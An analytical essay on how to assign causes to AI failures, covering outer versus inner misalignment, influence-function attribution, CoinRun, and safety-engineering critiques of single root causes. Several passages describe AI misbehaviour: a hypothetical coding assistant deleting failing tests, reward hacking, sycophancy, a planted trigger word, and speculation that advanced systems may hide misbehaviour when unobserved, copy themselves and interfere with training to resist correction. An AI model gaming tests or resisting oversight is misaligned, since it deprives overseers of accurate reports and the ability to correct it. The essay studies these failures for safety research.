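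Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, propose that people's causal intuitions depend on imagining how things could have gone differently, and that norms affect which alternatives seem relevant. These norms can be statistical (what usually happens) or evaluative (what ought to happen). It is more natural to imagine the professor following the rule and leaving the pen than to imagine the assistant leaving one she was allowed to take.

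If this is right, it predicts much of the ordinary use of "outer" and "inner". There is a strong norm that designers should reward what they want. A reward that gives a boat points for going in circles violates that norm, so people imagine a better reward and blame the bad one. There is hardly any norm about which of several equally rewarded policies a network should learn, so people tend to mention inductive bias only when they can't find anything wrong with the reward, as in CoinRun. An investigator could classify every failure this way without comparing any failure rates.

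The verdict could also change with professional habits. Platform games normally put the goal at the far end of a level, so the fixed coin in CoinRun doesn't stand out as a mistake. If developers routinely moved the goal around when training agents, leaving it in one place would break a norm, and people would probably name the fixed coin as the cause, even though the training run and the agent would be the same.

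Timing has a similar effect. When two people do the same thing one after the other, subjects in experiments tend to name the later person as the cause, but this tendency almost disappears if only the earlier person broke a norm. Similarly, when a model has gone through several stages of training, investigators may blame the last stage even if an earlier one contributed to the failure, unless the earlier stage involved something that developers know they should not do.

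This doesn't mean that causation itself depends on norms. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that people are more likely to single out norm violations, but argues that the experiments better support an account of causation without norms. On such an account, the assistant taking a pen and the professor taking a pen are both causes of the shortage, and norms influence which one people choose when they mention only one.

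Chockler and Halpern's definitions also help to separate blame from causation. They define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what that person believed before acting. A doctor who gives a patient a drug with a fatal side effect may be fully responsible for the death in the causal sense, because the patient would have lived without the drug, but she bears no blame if she could not have known about the side effect. Designers who fixed the coin's position could have a responsibility of 1 but little blame if nobody had yet seen an agent learn the wrong goal in this way. If nine agents had already done so, the designers would have much less excuse, although the causal structure would be the same.

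Someone who calls the reward the "primary" cause may therefore be making a factual claim or expressing an interest. If they mean that correcting this reward would have prevented more failures than switching to that learner, they are making a factual claim that experiments can check, even though an interest determined which learner to consider. If they only mean that the designers should have got the reward right, or know how to repair it, they are expressing an interest. A team that can't change the network it was given has good reason to look for the cause in its own reward, but another team that controls the network could look at the same four failure rates and start with the learner.

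## Measuring how much would have had to change

Comparing failure rates shows how much a particular corrected reward and a particular replacement learner would each have helped. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo suggests starting instead with the desired result, a policy that doesn't misbehave in the new environment, and then asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to produce it.

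Ngo calls a failure a clear example of outer misalignment if a few training examples had a large effect on the misbehaviour and the designers could easily have corrected them. He calls it a clear example of inner misalignment if the inductive biases towards misbehaviour were so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. Cases in between are a matter of degree. To measure this, he suggests using techniques that assign responsibility for a system's outputs to individual training examples, but he doesn't work out the details.

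### The smallest correction

Suppose a learner A trains with the reward R on the training distribution d. Let m(R, d, A) be how often the finished policy misbehaves in the situations that matter, averaged over many training runs. Let D(R, R′) be the distance between the actual reward and an altered one, and let δ be the highest rate of misbehaviour that the developers would accept. The correction cost of the reward is

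K_reward = the smallest D(R, R′) for which m(R′, d, A) ≤ δ

A low cost points to the reward and a high cost to inductive bias. If no altered reward works, the cost is infinite.

A useless correction can satisfy the formula as it stands. For example, if the reward is always zero, the policy stays more or less random, so the boat doesn't circle the lagoon collecting points. The developers therefore need a second condition, that the policy trained with R′ does its task acceptably well.

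The altered reward doesn't have to be more correct than the original. For example, a small penalty for each shield might have stopped the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, even though shields were useful in training and the designers had no reason to discourage collecting them. A low correction cost therefore shows that different rewards could have prevented the failure, but not that the original rewards were wrong. Investigators could consider only correct altered rewards, but they would then have to choose between competing standards for correct feedback.

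How much would have had to change also depends on which rewards are technically possible. Rewards based on activations would add new versions of R′, which could reduce the change required and so reclassify an inner failure as an outer one. Ngo considers this an advantage of his definition, because designers can more easily fix a failure they can trace to a missing penalty.

Finally, somebody has to choose D. In CoastRunners, the designers could have set the value of three targets to zero, which is a tiny change to the scoring rule. But the agent hit those targets repeatedly in training, so that change would have altered a huge number of individual scores. Ngo's phrase about a few easily corrected examples suggests counting individual scores, and by that count CoastRunners, the standard example of outer misalignment, seems to require a huge number of corrections.

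### Comparing rewards with learners

The matching cost for the learner keeps the reward and the training distribution fixed:

K_learner = the smallest Δ(A, A′) for which m(R, d, A′) ≤ δ

Here Δ is a distance between learning procedures, which has no obvious definition. An engineer can change the starting parameters, the optimizer, the network size or the KL penalty, and it makes little sense to ask whether doubling the penalty is a larger change than adding a layer.

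In *CoinRun* (2023), the researchers changed the learner but kept the scoring rule. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels where the coin had moved, only 3.63 points better than a policy that randomly alternated between three ways of moving right. The researchers then used a different algorithm, ACE, and report that it generalized to the correct goal. However, the ACE agent also kept learning, without rewards, on test levels that the standard agent had not trained on, so the two agents differed in their data as well as their algorithms.

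Even if we had a good distance measure for each factor, the two distances would be in different units. One might be a number of corrected scores and the other a change in a penalty, so we couldn't say which was larger without choosing how to convert between them.

One way to compare changes to the rewards with changes to the learner is by what they cost. Suppose developers could prevent a failure either by having raters correct 2,000 training examples or by running four trial trainings to find a better KL penalty. If raters charge 5 dollars per example and each trial costs 20,000 dollars, correcting the rewards costs 10,000 dollars and changing the learner costs 80,000. If only doctors can judge the examples, and they charge 50 dollars each, correcting the rewards costs 100,000 dollars, so changing the learner is cheaper. If "primary cause" meant the factor that is cheaper to correct, the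 primary cause of the failure would depend on how much the raters charge.

Ngo's definition depends only on how much the reward would have had to change, so it doesn't require an exchange rate. But it does require a threshold for what counts as a large change, and that threshold is as much a choice as an exchange rate would be.

### Moving the coin

The first version of the CoinRun study, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), comes closest to measuring how much the training levels would have had to change to correct the failure. Koch and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of its training levels (0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent). They tested the agents on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted how often each one ran to the end of the level without the coin.

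This failure happened less often the more varied the training levels were. One reader of the results noted that moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels cut the failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of these levels increased, and guessed that they had learned that running right wasn't enough but couldn't yet do anything more complicated.

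In a separate replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Their results average ten training runs. This change moved the coin only a short distance but affected most of the training levels, whereas Koch and colleagues changed few levels but could move the coin a long way in each. Even in this simple game, how much the training levels had to change depends on whether we measure the distance the coin moved or count the levels changed.

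In both experiments the researchers changed d, not R. On the original levels, a new scoring rule might have helped through some side effect on learning, but the agent could not have learned from it whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. K_reward is therefore infinite, or close to it, and the failure counts as inner.

But Ngo associates the need for a large change in the reward with a strong bias, and the bias in CoinRun was weak enough that moving a few coins overcame much of it. The reward would have had to change a lot because the training levels contained no information about which goal was right. Measuring the change needed in the reward can't distinguish a learner that ignores the evidence from one that never received any. A third measure, of how much d would have had to change, would help to tell them apart.

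Theory also suggests that a small share of informative levels can be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) scales total rewards to between 0 and 1. It calls a level distinguishing if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can fall short of the best possible score there by more than some amount C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose training stops at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best.

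A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can end with that policy. A policy that loses more than C on every distinguishing level has an average loss of more than αC, so it does not score well enough if αC ≥ ε. With ε = 0.01 and C = 0.5, the failure is possible when up to 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, and 2 percent are enough to rule out a policy that loses more than 0.5 on each of them. The theorem does not account for inductive bias, so it establishes which failures are possible but not how likely they are.

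The same researchers propose letting an adversary pick the training levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin will then keep meeting levels where the coin has moved. They prove that a policy that does nearly as well as possible against a perfect adversary cannot misgeneralize within the given set of levels. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed. The approach assumes that the reward is reliable on the unusual levels too. It also makes the three costs hard to distinguish, because the learning procedure chooses its own training distribution.

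### From a behaviour back to its examples

Searching through altered rewards would take far too many training runs for a large model. Ngo has in mind data attribution techniques, which start from a finished model and estimate which training examples contributed to its behaviour.

The first step is to express the behaviour as a number φ that depends on the model's parameters θ, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. φ has to vary smoothly with θ, so it can't be a yes-or-no judgement of whether the model misbehaved. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence as how much φ changes when that example is given more or less weight in training.

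The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, this is usually infeasible, since measuring every example in a set of 100,000 would take 100,000 new training runs. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, make a very small change to an example's weight instead of removing it.

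Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over n training examples, and give one example z a small extra weight w:

θ̂(w) = argmin_θ [ (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) + w · L(z, θ) ]

At a minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to w, at w = 0, shows how the parameters would move:

dθ̂/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by the gradient of φ gives the effect on the behaviour:

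influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last factor, ∇L, is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrain. The first factor, ∇φ, measures how much that change affects the behaviour. Removing the example means setting w to −1/n, so the predicted change in φ is −1/n times the influence.

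The formula explains why moving the coin in a few levels could matter so much. The ordinary levels constrain the sum of the agent's attractions to the coin and to the end of the level, but not the balance between them. Training on a level with a moved coin shifts exactly that balance.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real language model. A network with 1.5 billion parameters has a Hessian with more than two quintillion entries, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so researchers use approximations. TracIn skips the Hessian and adds up how well the gradients of the training example and the behaviour align at several points during training. TRAK first compresses the gradients with random projections.

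These estimates often differ from what happens when somebody changes the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting examples. Different families of methods can also give different results for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company might do this to blame a data supplier instead of its own training procedure.

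### A planted trigger

Influence is harder to estimate in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training data. Suppose we remove the points that the boat earned the first time it hit the lagoon's targets. If those points led the boat to keep circling there, removing them would also have prevented thousands of later laps. The influence formula treats those laps as fixed, so it underestimates the effect of the first points. But the boat might have hit the targets again by chance an hour later, in which case removing the first points would have changed very little.

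Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal first gave the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT", then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the model's responses could earn an 8-point bonus for containing QZXBT. An attribution method passes if it finds the responses that received the bonus.

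In an earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus was available throughout, Nautiyal used retraining to check that the bonus was a cause. Removing the boosted responses lowered the rate at which the model answered "frobnitz" with QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference in any run. But in the first run the model still gave the answer about 65 percent of the time afterwards, because it had already learned the link from the ten examples. The rewards clearly contributed in that run, but correcting them would not have been enough to prevent the behavior.

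The attribution methods seemed to work at first. Each method ranked all the responses, and Nautiyal checked how many of the top-ranked ones had received the bonus.

| Share of top-ranked responses that had received the bonus | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Gradient similarity to the behaviour | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| TRAK-style method | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| TracInCP, a version of TracIn | 40% | 39% | 41% |
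| Size of the gradient alone | 42% | 40% | 39% |

The last row undermines the result, because ranking by gradient size uses no information about the behaviour and still did about as well as the methods that do. The bonus created the differences in score that GRPO learns from, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something. Within those steps, all of them did about as well as guessing, partly because the recorded gradients combined all the responses in a step, so the methods couldn't separate one response from another.

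Nautiyal then calculated a gradient for each response separately, using new responses from a saved copy of the model because the logs had not kept the original text. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a response containing QZXBT above a response to the same prompt without it, after correcting for fluency. Guessing would score 0.5. Similarity to the behaviour scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, while gradient size alone scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. With a fresh set of responses from the same copy of the second model, the similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is no longer clearly better than guessing.

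In all three runs, the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from natural occurrences of the word. A few such tokens have little weight in a whole response, so attribution to particular words may work better than attribution to responses.

The model was small and had one artificial habit, so larger models or other algorithms may behave differently. But a nonsense word is easy to spot, so a method that can't reliably find its origin is unlikely to do better with a habit like flattery. Classifying a failure as outer or inner from a single attribution score in reinforcement learning would be rash.

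### Large effects from few examples

The proposal would fail even with perfect attribution, because an example's influence depends on the learner as well as on the example. H and the gradients in the formula are both specific to a particular network. If a learner strongly tends to carry behavior from one task to another, a few bad examples will look very influential.

A toy model with three adjustable numbers, s, p and r, shows how. Its tendency to write bad code is ks + p, and its tendency to give bad advice is ks + r. Both tasks share s, and k sets how heavily the network relies on it. The rest of training pulls all three numbers towards zero, with a loss of ½(s² + p² + r²). We then add a few examples of bad code, with a total weight of 0.1 and a loss of ½(ks + p − 1)². None of the examples concerns advice.

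| Reliance on the shared number | Predicted rise in bad code | Predicted rise in bad advice | Rise in bad code after retraining | Rise in bad advice after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| k = 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| k = 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The influence formula's predictions are too high when the effect is large, because the formula extrapolates linearly from a small change in weight. The true values, obtained by retraining, follow the same pattern. The bad examples are identical in every row, but their effect on advice ranges from zero to 0.45 depending on the learner.

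The last row is the clearest outer failure by Ngo's criterion, since a few examples had a large effect and deleting them would remove the bad advice completely. But it also has the strongest bias towards spreading. Emergent misalignment is ambiguous in the same way, because the bad examples may be few and easy to delete, but the spread depends on the model's starting parameters.

The proposal tells the developers what to delete, which is enough of a diagnosis if they only want to repair this model. To predict what the next small mistake in the data will do, they also need to know about k. They could learn this by measuring the influence of the same examples in several different learners, which takes more than one attribution score.

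The criterion can also miss a bad reward. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues (2026) on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its users. The cause was spread across the whole set of human preferences used in training, so filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data. An investigator who counts examples would find that many had to change, and would blame inductive bias. But if raters slightly prefer agreement throughout the data, the feedback is at fault, and one new instruction to the raters might correct it.

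Other attempts to trace unwanted behaviour have similar limits. Nautiyal describes a study by Vetter and colleagues (2026) that linked emergent misalignment to documents that activate certain "persona" features in the network. The study established only a correlation. Showing that the documents caused the behaviour would require retraining the model without them.

### When training continues

This measure assumes that training ends before the policy goes into use. Ngo expects very capable systems to keep learning from feedback after release, so he extends the definition to cover them. The extended definition concerns how easily feedback can change the policy's goals once the policy has started to misbehave.

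If a few corrections are enough to stop the misbehaviour, the designers' choice of rewards during deployment was primarily responsible for any bad outcome, because better rewards would quickly have steered the policy away from it. Ngo calls this an online outer alignment failure. If the goals hardly respond to correction, the rewards given during deployment were not primarily responsible. The same failure can take far more correction a year into training than in the first week, so perhaps better rewards earlier, when the goals were less fixed, would easily have prevented it. Or perhaps the inductive bias was too strong for any rewards to overcome.

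The natural measure is the number of updates with correct feedback needed to bring misbehaviour below δ. The uneven recovery of models that had learned to always answer A suggests that this number can differ a lot between models.

Ngo sees reasons to expect either result in more advanced systems. Such systems may learn from few examples, and so respond quickly to correction. But it may be much easier to change such a system's beliefs than its goals. If people penalize it for an action, it may learn only that they usually detect that kind of action, and continue when it predicts that they won't. Counting updates until the misbehaviour disappears would then give a misleadingly low number. Developers would also have to test the system in situations where it doesn't expect anyone to notice.

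Ngo asks whether the limit for an outer failure should be 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates, but says the idea is useful without a sharp boundary. To set one, he suggests using an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that the value of online feedback depends on how fast a policy can cause a catastrophe. For example, if a system needs 1,000 updates and gets one per minute, correcting it takes almost 17 hours. That is fast enough if serious harm requires weeks of misbehaviour, but too slow if the system can disable human control within an hour. The limit therefore depends on the system's surroundings as well as its training, so two copies of the same policy could fall on different sides of it.

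A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that the number of updates would matter in the most worrying cases. A system that could secretly copy itself to another server and didn't want people to change it would probably also interfere with its training so that the feedback had no effect. No number of updates would then be enough, even if the system's goals would have changed easily without the interference.

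## Why safety engineers distrust the single root cause

Engineers who investigate crashes, explosions and failed rockets have argued for decades about whether an accident has one main cause. Many now think that looking for a main cause makes another accident more likely. Most of their arguments aren't specific to aircraft or chemical plants, so several also apply to trained models.

### Direct, contributing and root causes

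Official investigators usually sort causes by how close they are to the failure. *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide* (Duphily, 2014) collects the terms that American space contractors use. The direct or proximate cause is the event or condition closest to the failure, such as a bad solder joint. A contributing cause does not produce the failure alone, though sometimes the failure could not happen without it. The root cause is the "ultimate cause or causes" whose elimination would have prevented the failure.

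The last definition is the but-for test with the word "ultimate" added. According to the same guide, removing a proximate cause would also have prevented the failure, and so would removing some contributing causes. A root cause therefore differs from the others because it is further back, but the definition doesn't specify how far back an investigator should go. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) acknowledges that the agency's guidelines and training courses contained several definitions of the term, and that people had interpreted it in many ways.

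Other investigators follow *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, written for US Department of Energy facilities, and select one direct cause, one root cause and up to three contributing causes. The root cause is the one whose correction will prevent a recurrence and have the most widespread effect. It must also explain the direct cause, so if a valve leaked, restating that it leaked isn't enough. Two careful investigators, each following one of these two documents, could name different root causes for the same leak.

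The level of the cause also determines the kind of repair. Duphily distinguishes remedial action, which makes the failed unit work properly, from corrective action, which changes the design or the manufacturing process. If engineers take only remedial action, an identical unit from the same factory may fail in the same way. For a language model, filtering out bad answers would be remedial, and changing the rewards or the training data for the next model would be corrective.

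### Asking why five times

A popular method for getting from the direct cause to the root cause is the "five whys", which engineers associate with the car maker Toyota. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer until reaching the fifth.

Suppose a coding assistant deletes a customer's failing tests instead of repairing the code, and three employees of the company that built it each ask why. (The example is invented.)

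| Question | Reward engineer | Training researcher | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it delete the tests? | Training rewarded it for having no failing tests | It treated the customer's project like a training task | Nobody noticed the habit before release |
| Why? | The checker counted failing tests and ignored missing ones | Every training task was a practice project whose tests nobody needed | Reviewers read one training transcript in a thousand |
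| Why? | An engineer copied the checker from an older project | The team had no permission to train on real projects | The review team had two members |
| Why? | Nobody had to review a copied checker | Nobody had asked customers for permission | The company had moved the other reviewers to the product launch |
| Why? | The company had no rules about checkers | Finding new training data was nobody's job | A competitor had announced a release date |

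All fifteen answers can be true at once. The chains diverge at the first answer because each person starts from the part of the system they know. In the earlier sections' terms, the reward engineer has found an incorrect reward, and the researcher has found a gap in the training distribution. The engineer will therefore propose rules for checkers, the researcher will propose hiring someone to find data, and the manager will want to change how the company schedules launches.

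The engineer who writes Kitchen Soap, a blog about running large websites, repeats two objections to the method. The method assumes that each symptom has one sufficient cause, and it can give different results when repeated. He still thinks it can help an organization start thinking critically about a failure.

Investigators can avoid the first problem by letting the chain branch. They draw a fault tree, with the failure at the top and, below each event, everything that could have led to it. A tree can hold all three of the employees' chains, but investigators still have to decide where each branch ends and which branch to call the root cause.

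### Several failures at once

One argument against a single root cause is that one fault is rarely enough to cause a disaster in a nuclear plant or an airliner, because these systems have backup equipment, automatic shutdowns and physical barriers. The psychologist James Reason concluded that accidents in such systems need several chains of events to come together, each necessary and none sufficient. Many of these causes are present long before the accident starts. Reason compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the holes are weaknesses and an accident happens when they line up. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied failures in complex systems, similarly described their causes as "each necessary but only jointly sufficient".

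A small calculation shows why blaming one barrier can be a mistake. Suppose a plant has three barriers that each fail independently one time in a hundred, so a fault gets past all three one time in a million. A budget cut then leaves all three badly maintained. Each now fails one time in ten, and a fault gets through one time in a thousand. After an accident, an investigator blames the last barrier and has it fully repaired. This lowers the rate to one in 10,000, which is still a hundred times higher than before the cut. Restoring the maintenance budget would have returned it to one in a million.

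Even when an accident required several failures, an investigator could reasonably call one of them the root cause. Removing any necessary factor would have prevented the accident, so the investigator could name the one that is easiest to remove. Kitchen Soap objects that people then believe they are safe from future accidents. It criticizes Reason's model for the same reason, since a row of slices suggests that plugging one hole is enough. Plugging a hole stops the same sequence from happening again, but the next accident may get through different holes.

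### Accidents without a broken part

Some accidents happen without any part failing. For example, a building may rely on locked doors to keep visitors out of a laboratory, while its fire alarm unlocks every door so that people can escape. If burnt toast sets off the alarm, a visitor can walk into the laboratory and get hurt, even though the alarm and the locks both worked as intended.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents of this sort are inevitable in some technologies, because the parts interact in more ways than anyone can foresee and events move too fast for operators to stop them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reached a related conclusion but does not claim that such accidents are inevitable. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, so a system can be unsafe even if all its parts are reliable.

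The burnt toast still passes the but-for test, since the accident would not have happened without it. The accident also would not have happened if the alarm had left the laboratory locked, but then a fire might have trapped somebody inside. Nobody had decided how the alarm and the locks should work together, and an investigator who inspects one part at a time will not find that problem.

High reliability theorists disagree with Perrow. They argue that a well-run organization can compensate for human mistakes, and that a system whose components are all highly reliable will itself be safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle, draws on both theories but finds neither entirely suitable. The board worried that people who think accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could have prevented. But it agreed with Perrow's side that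 extra warning systems make an organization more complex and can cause failures of their own. Adding another layer of defense, the obvious repair under Reason's model, can therefore make a system less safe.

### Where the search ends

Every cause has earlier causes, so a search backwards from an accident could go on forever. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix. In *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes what investigators accept as a "good" cause. Such a cause fits the current norms for explanations, belongs to a known part or activity of the system, and is something people can do something about at an affordable cost. Hollnagel and Macleod conclude in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that determining a cause is a social or psychological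 process and never completely free of bias.

Duphily, who defends root-cause analysis, lists reasons why space programmes missed the true cause of a failure. Some teams started with a likely cause and looked for evidence to support it, and others closed the investigation early to protect the schedule. In some cases, fixing the actual cause would have required a redesign that the programme considered too painful.

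Naming more causes does not solve this problem, since investigators also stopped looking at some point behind each cause on the longer list. Stopping at something fixable is sensible if the purpose is to prevent the next accident, as long as the investigators present it as what they chose to fix. If they present it as the origin of the accident, readers will think that no earlier cause needs attention.

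### Accidents as failures of control

In Leveson's alternative, an organization controls its dangerous processes much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. A controller, which can be a machine, an operator, a manager or a regulator, acts on a process, gets feedback and adjusts its actions. It must keep the process within limits that Leveson calls safety constraints. An accident means that the controls failed to enforce a constraint, so the investigator asks why they were inadequate and doesn't have to find an event that started everything.

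CAST is Leveson's procedure for applying her theory to past accidents. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn students about "root cause seduction". Assuming that a root cause exists gives people an illusion of control, and they keep fixing symptoms without fixing the process that produces them.

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, applied the procedure to a machine-learning failure. A health system had too few places in its programme for patients with complex needs. Developers trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, and used the prediction as a stand-in for medical need. The resulting system automatically enrolled patients with scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black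 patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Some groups use essential medical services less than they need to, so their claims made them look healthier than they were.

In the first of CAST's five steps, investigators identify the loss, the hazard that led to it, the violated safety constraint and the events shortly before the loss. Here the hazard was that high-risk patients did not get into the programme, and the constraint was that they must. The investigators next diagram the control structure to show who gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. They then ask what each part of this structure contributed to the loss and why its behaviour made sense at the time.

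| Part of the structure | What it did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Chose cost as a measure of need | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure available and got no feedback after release |
| Administrators | Approved the model | They could not see how it worked and got no feedback on its effects |
| The model | Left out patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims rather than future needs |
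| Doctors | Left out such patients too | They trusted the model, and some of their own judgements had a similar bias |

In the fourth step, the investigators look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Walsh and Schulker found that the model had a great deal of authority, that nobody learned how its decisions turned out, and that the people with medical knowledge had little contact with the engineers. In the last step, the investigators propose improvements. Walsh and Schulker recommended predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and having medical experts help review the design. They also recommended that the health system publish anonymized results and consider giving the model a smaller role.

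This failure is easy to classify as outer or inner. The model learned what its developers trained it to predict, and the training target was wrong, so the failure is outer. That diagnosis leads to the recommendation to change the target, but not to the other recommendations, which would help the health system notice if chronic conditions also turned out to be a poor measure. According to the analysis, the engineers had no better measure available, yet its recommendations include one that doctors could probably have suggested earlier if anyone had asked them.

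Walsh and Schulker worked from a published incident and did not test whether their recommendations would have helped. They acknowledge that letting doctors make the final decision would work only if the doctors didn't share the model's bias.

### The loss of Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, with thirteen members and a staff of more than 120, investigated for nearly seven months. Its *Executive Summary* traces the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the wing and melted its aluminium structure until the wing failed.

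The Columbia investigation could have stopped at the physical cause, and NASA would have known what to do about the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that many investigations go only a little further. Investigators find the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it, and the organization then fixes the part and replaces or retrains the person. According to the Board, the danger is that people then believe they have solved the problem.

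The board decided that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It traced the organizational causes to the compromises NASA had made to get the shuttle approved and to the years of tight budgets and schedule pressure that followed. Managers had come to rely on past success instead of testing, and the organization kept safety concerns and dissenting opinions from reaching the people who made decisions.

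The history of the foam shows how these causes worked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight and that foam had come off on most of them. Since earlier shuttles had come home safely, managers gradually came to regard foam as a maintenance issue. During Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted images of the damaged wing, but managers thought pictures were unnecessary. The managers had decided that the strike was only a maintenance problem long before anyone had analysed it. The engineers' team had an unclear assignment and little direct contact with mission managers. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit, but the board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew.

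If NASA had done nothing more than stop the foam from coming off, managers would have continued to treat any fault as harmless once the shuttle had survived it a few times. Engineers would still have had trouble getting their worries heard, and the people responsible for safety would still have relied on funding from the programmes they were checking.

NASA had already lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. An official commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over the whole agency. NASA created an office that year but did not give its head that authority. In 1990, government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. Reviewers warned in 1999 that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation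 Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident, and that leaving them in place would create the conditions for another. The board also thought that Challenger had led managers to watch the engines and boosters closely, which made the foam easier to overlook.

Investigators could recover debris and trace the damage from the foam, but they couldn't test the organizational causes by flying the mission again under different management. Someone who looks for poor communication in a large organization will probably find it, even where nothing has gone wrong. The board partly answered this objection by comparing NASA with organizations that had done better. The US Navy's reactor programme, for example, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also noted that 2.9 percent of launches failed when an independent company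 verified them for the Air Force, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. These comparisons are suggestive, but reactors differ from shuttles, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways. The most persuasive evidence is that two different parts failed, 17 years apart, after the same kinds of decisions.

### In defence of root causes

Defenders of root-cause analysis can accept nearly all of this. Duphily's definition includes the phrase "cause or causes", so it allows for several. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of slides that teaches the method to engineers, criticizes people who stop at the immediate cause and tells investigators to look for organizational causes too. On this view, the Columbia board did a thorough root-cause analysis, and critics are attacking a careless version of the method. Root-cause analysis remains in wide use, and NASA's *Mishap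 Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) describes new support for staff who carry it out.

There is also a practical reason to find a specific, removable cause, because the failure can recur if investigators miss it. Duphily gives three examples. An anomaly in a reaction wheel, which turns a spacecraft, came back on a later flight, as did a satellite problem during the drop in pressure at launch. After a protective shroud failed to separate from a rocket, the investigators missed the true cause, and a shroud failed again on the next flight. They would have needed to find out what was wrong with the shroud even if they had also studied the organization.

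A systemic account can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody acts. One of the organizational causes of the Columbia accident was the lack of an agreed national vision for human spaceflight, which no engineer can fix by a deadline. The board sorted its recommendations so that it could name many causes and still tell NASA what to do first. Warwick reported for Flight International that NASA had to carry out 15 of the 29 before the shuttle could fly again. These mostly concerned the physical cause and included preventing foam loss, getting better pictures and learning to inspect and repair the shuttle in orbit. Most of the others concerned the organization and were conditions for continuing to fly in the longer term.

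This defence works against the argument that accidents need several failures, because a method that allows several causes can list them all. It is weaker against Rasmussen's point about where investigators stop. Forms that ask for one root cause encourage investigators to stop early, even if their training recommends otherwise. The Energy Department's guidance tells investigators to avoid simple excuses such as blaming an employee, but still requires them to select a single root cause.

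Hospitals borrowed root-cause analysis from industries such as aviation, but it has disappointed many healthcare researchers. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues argued that the name encourages people to look for a single cause. They also criticized hospitals for often responding with weak measures, such as more training. An analysis can take 20 to 90 hours of staff time, often from people with no background in safety engineering.

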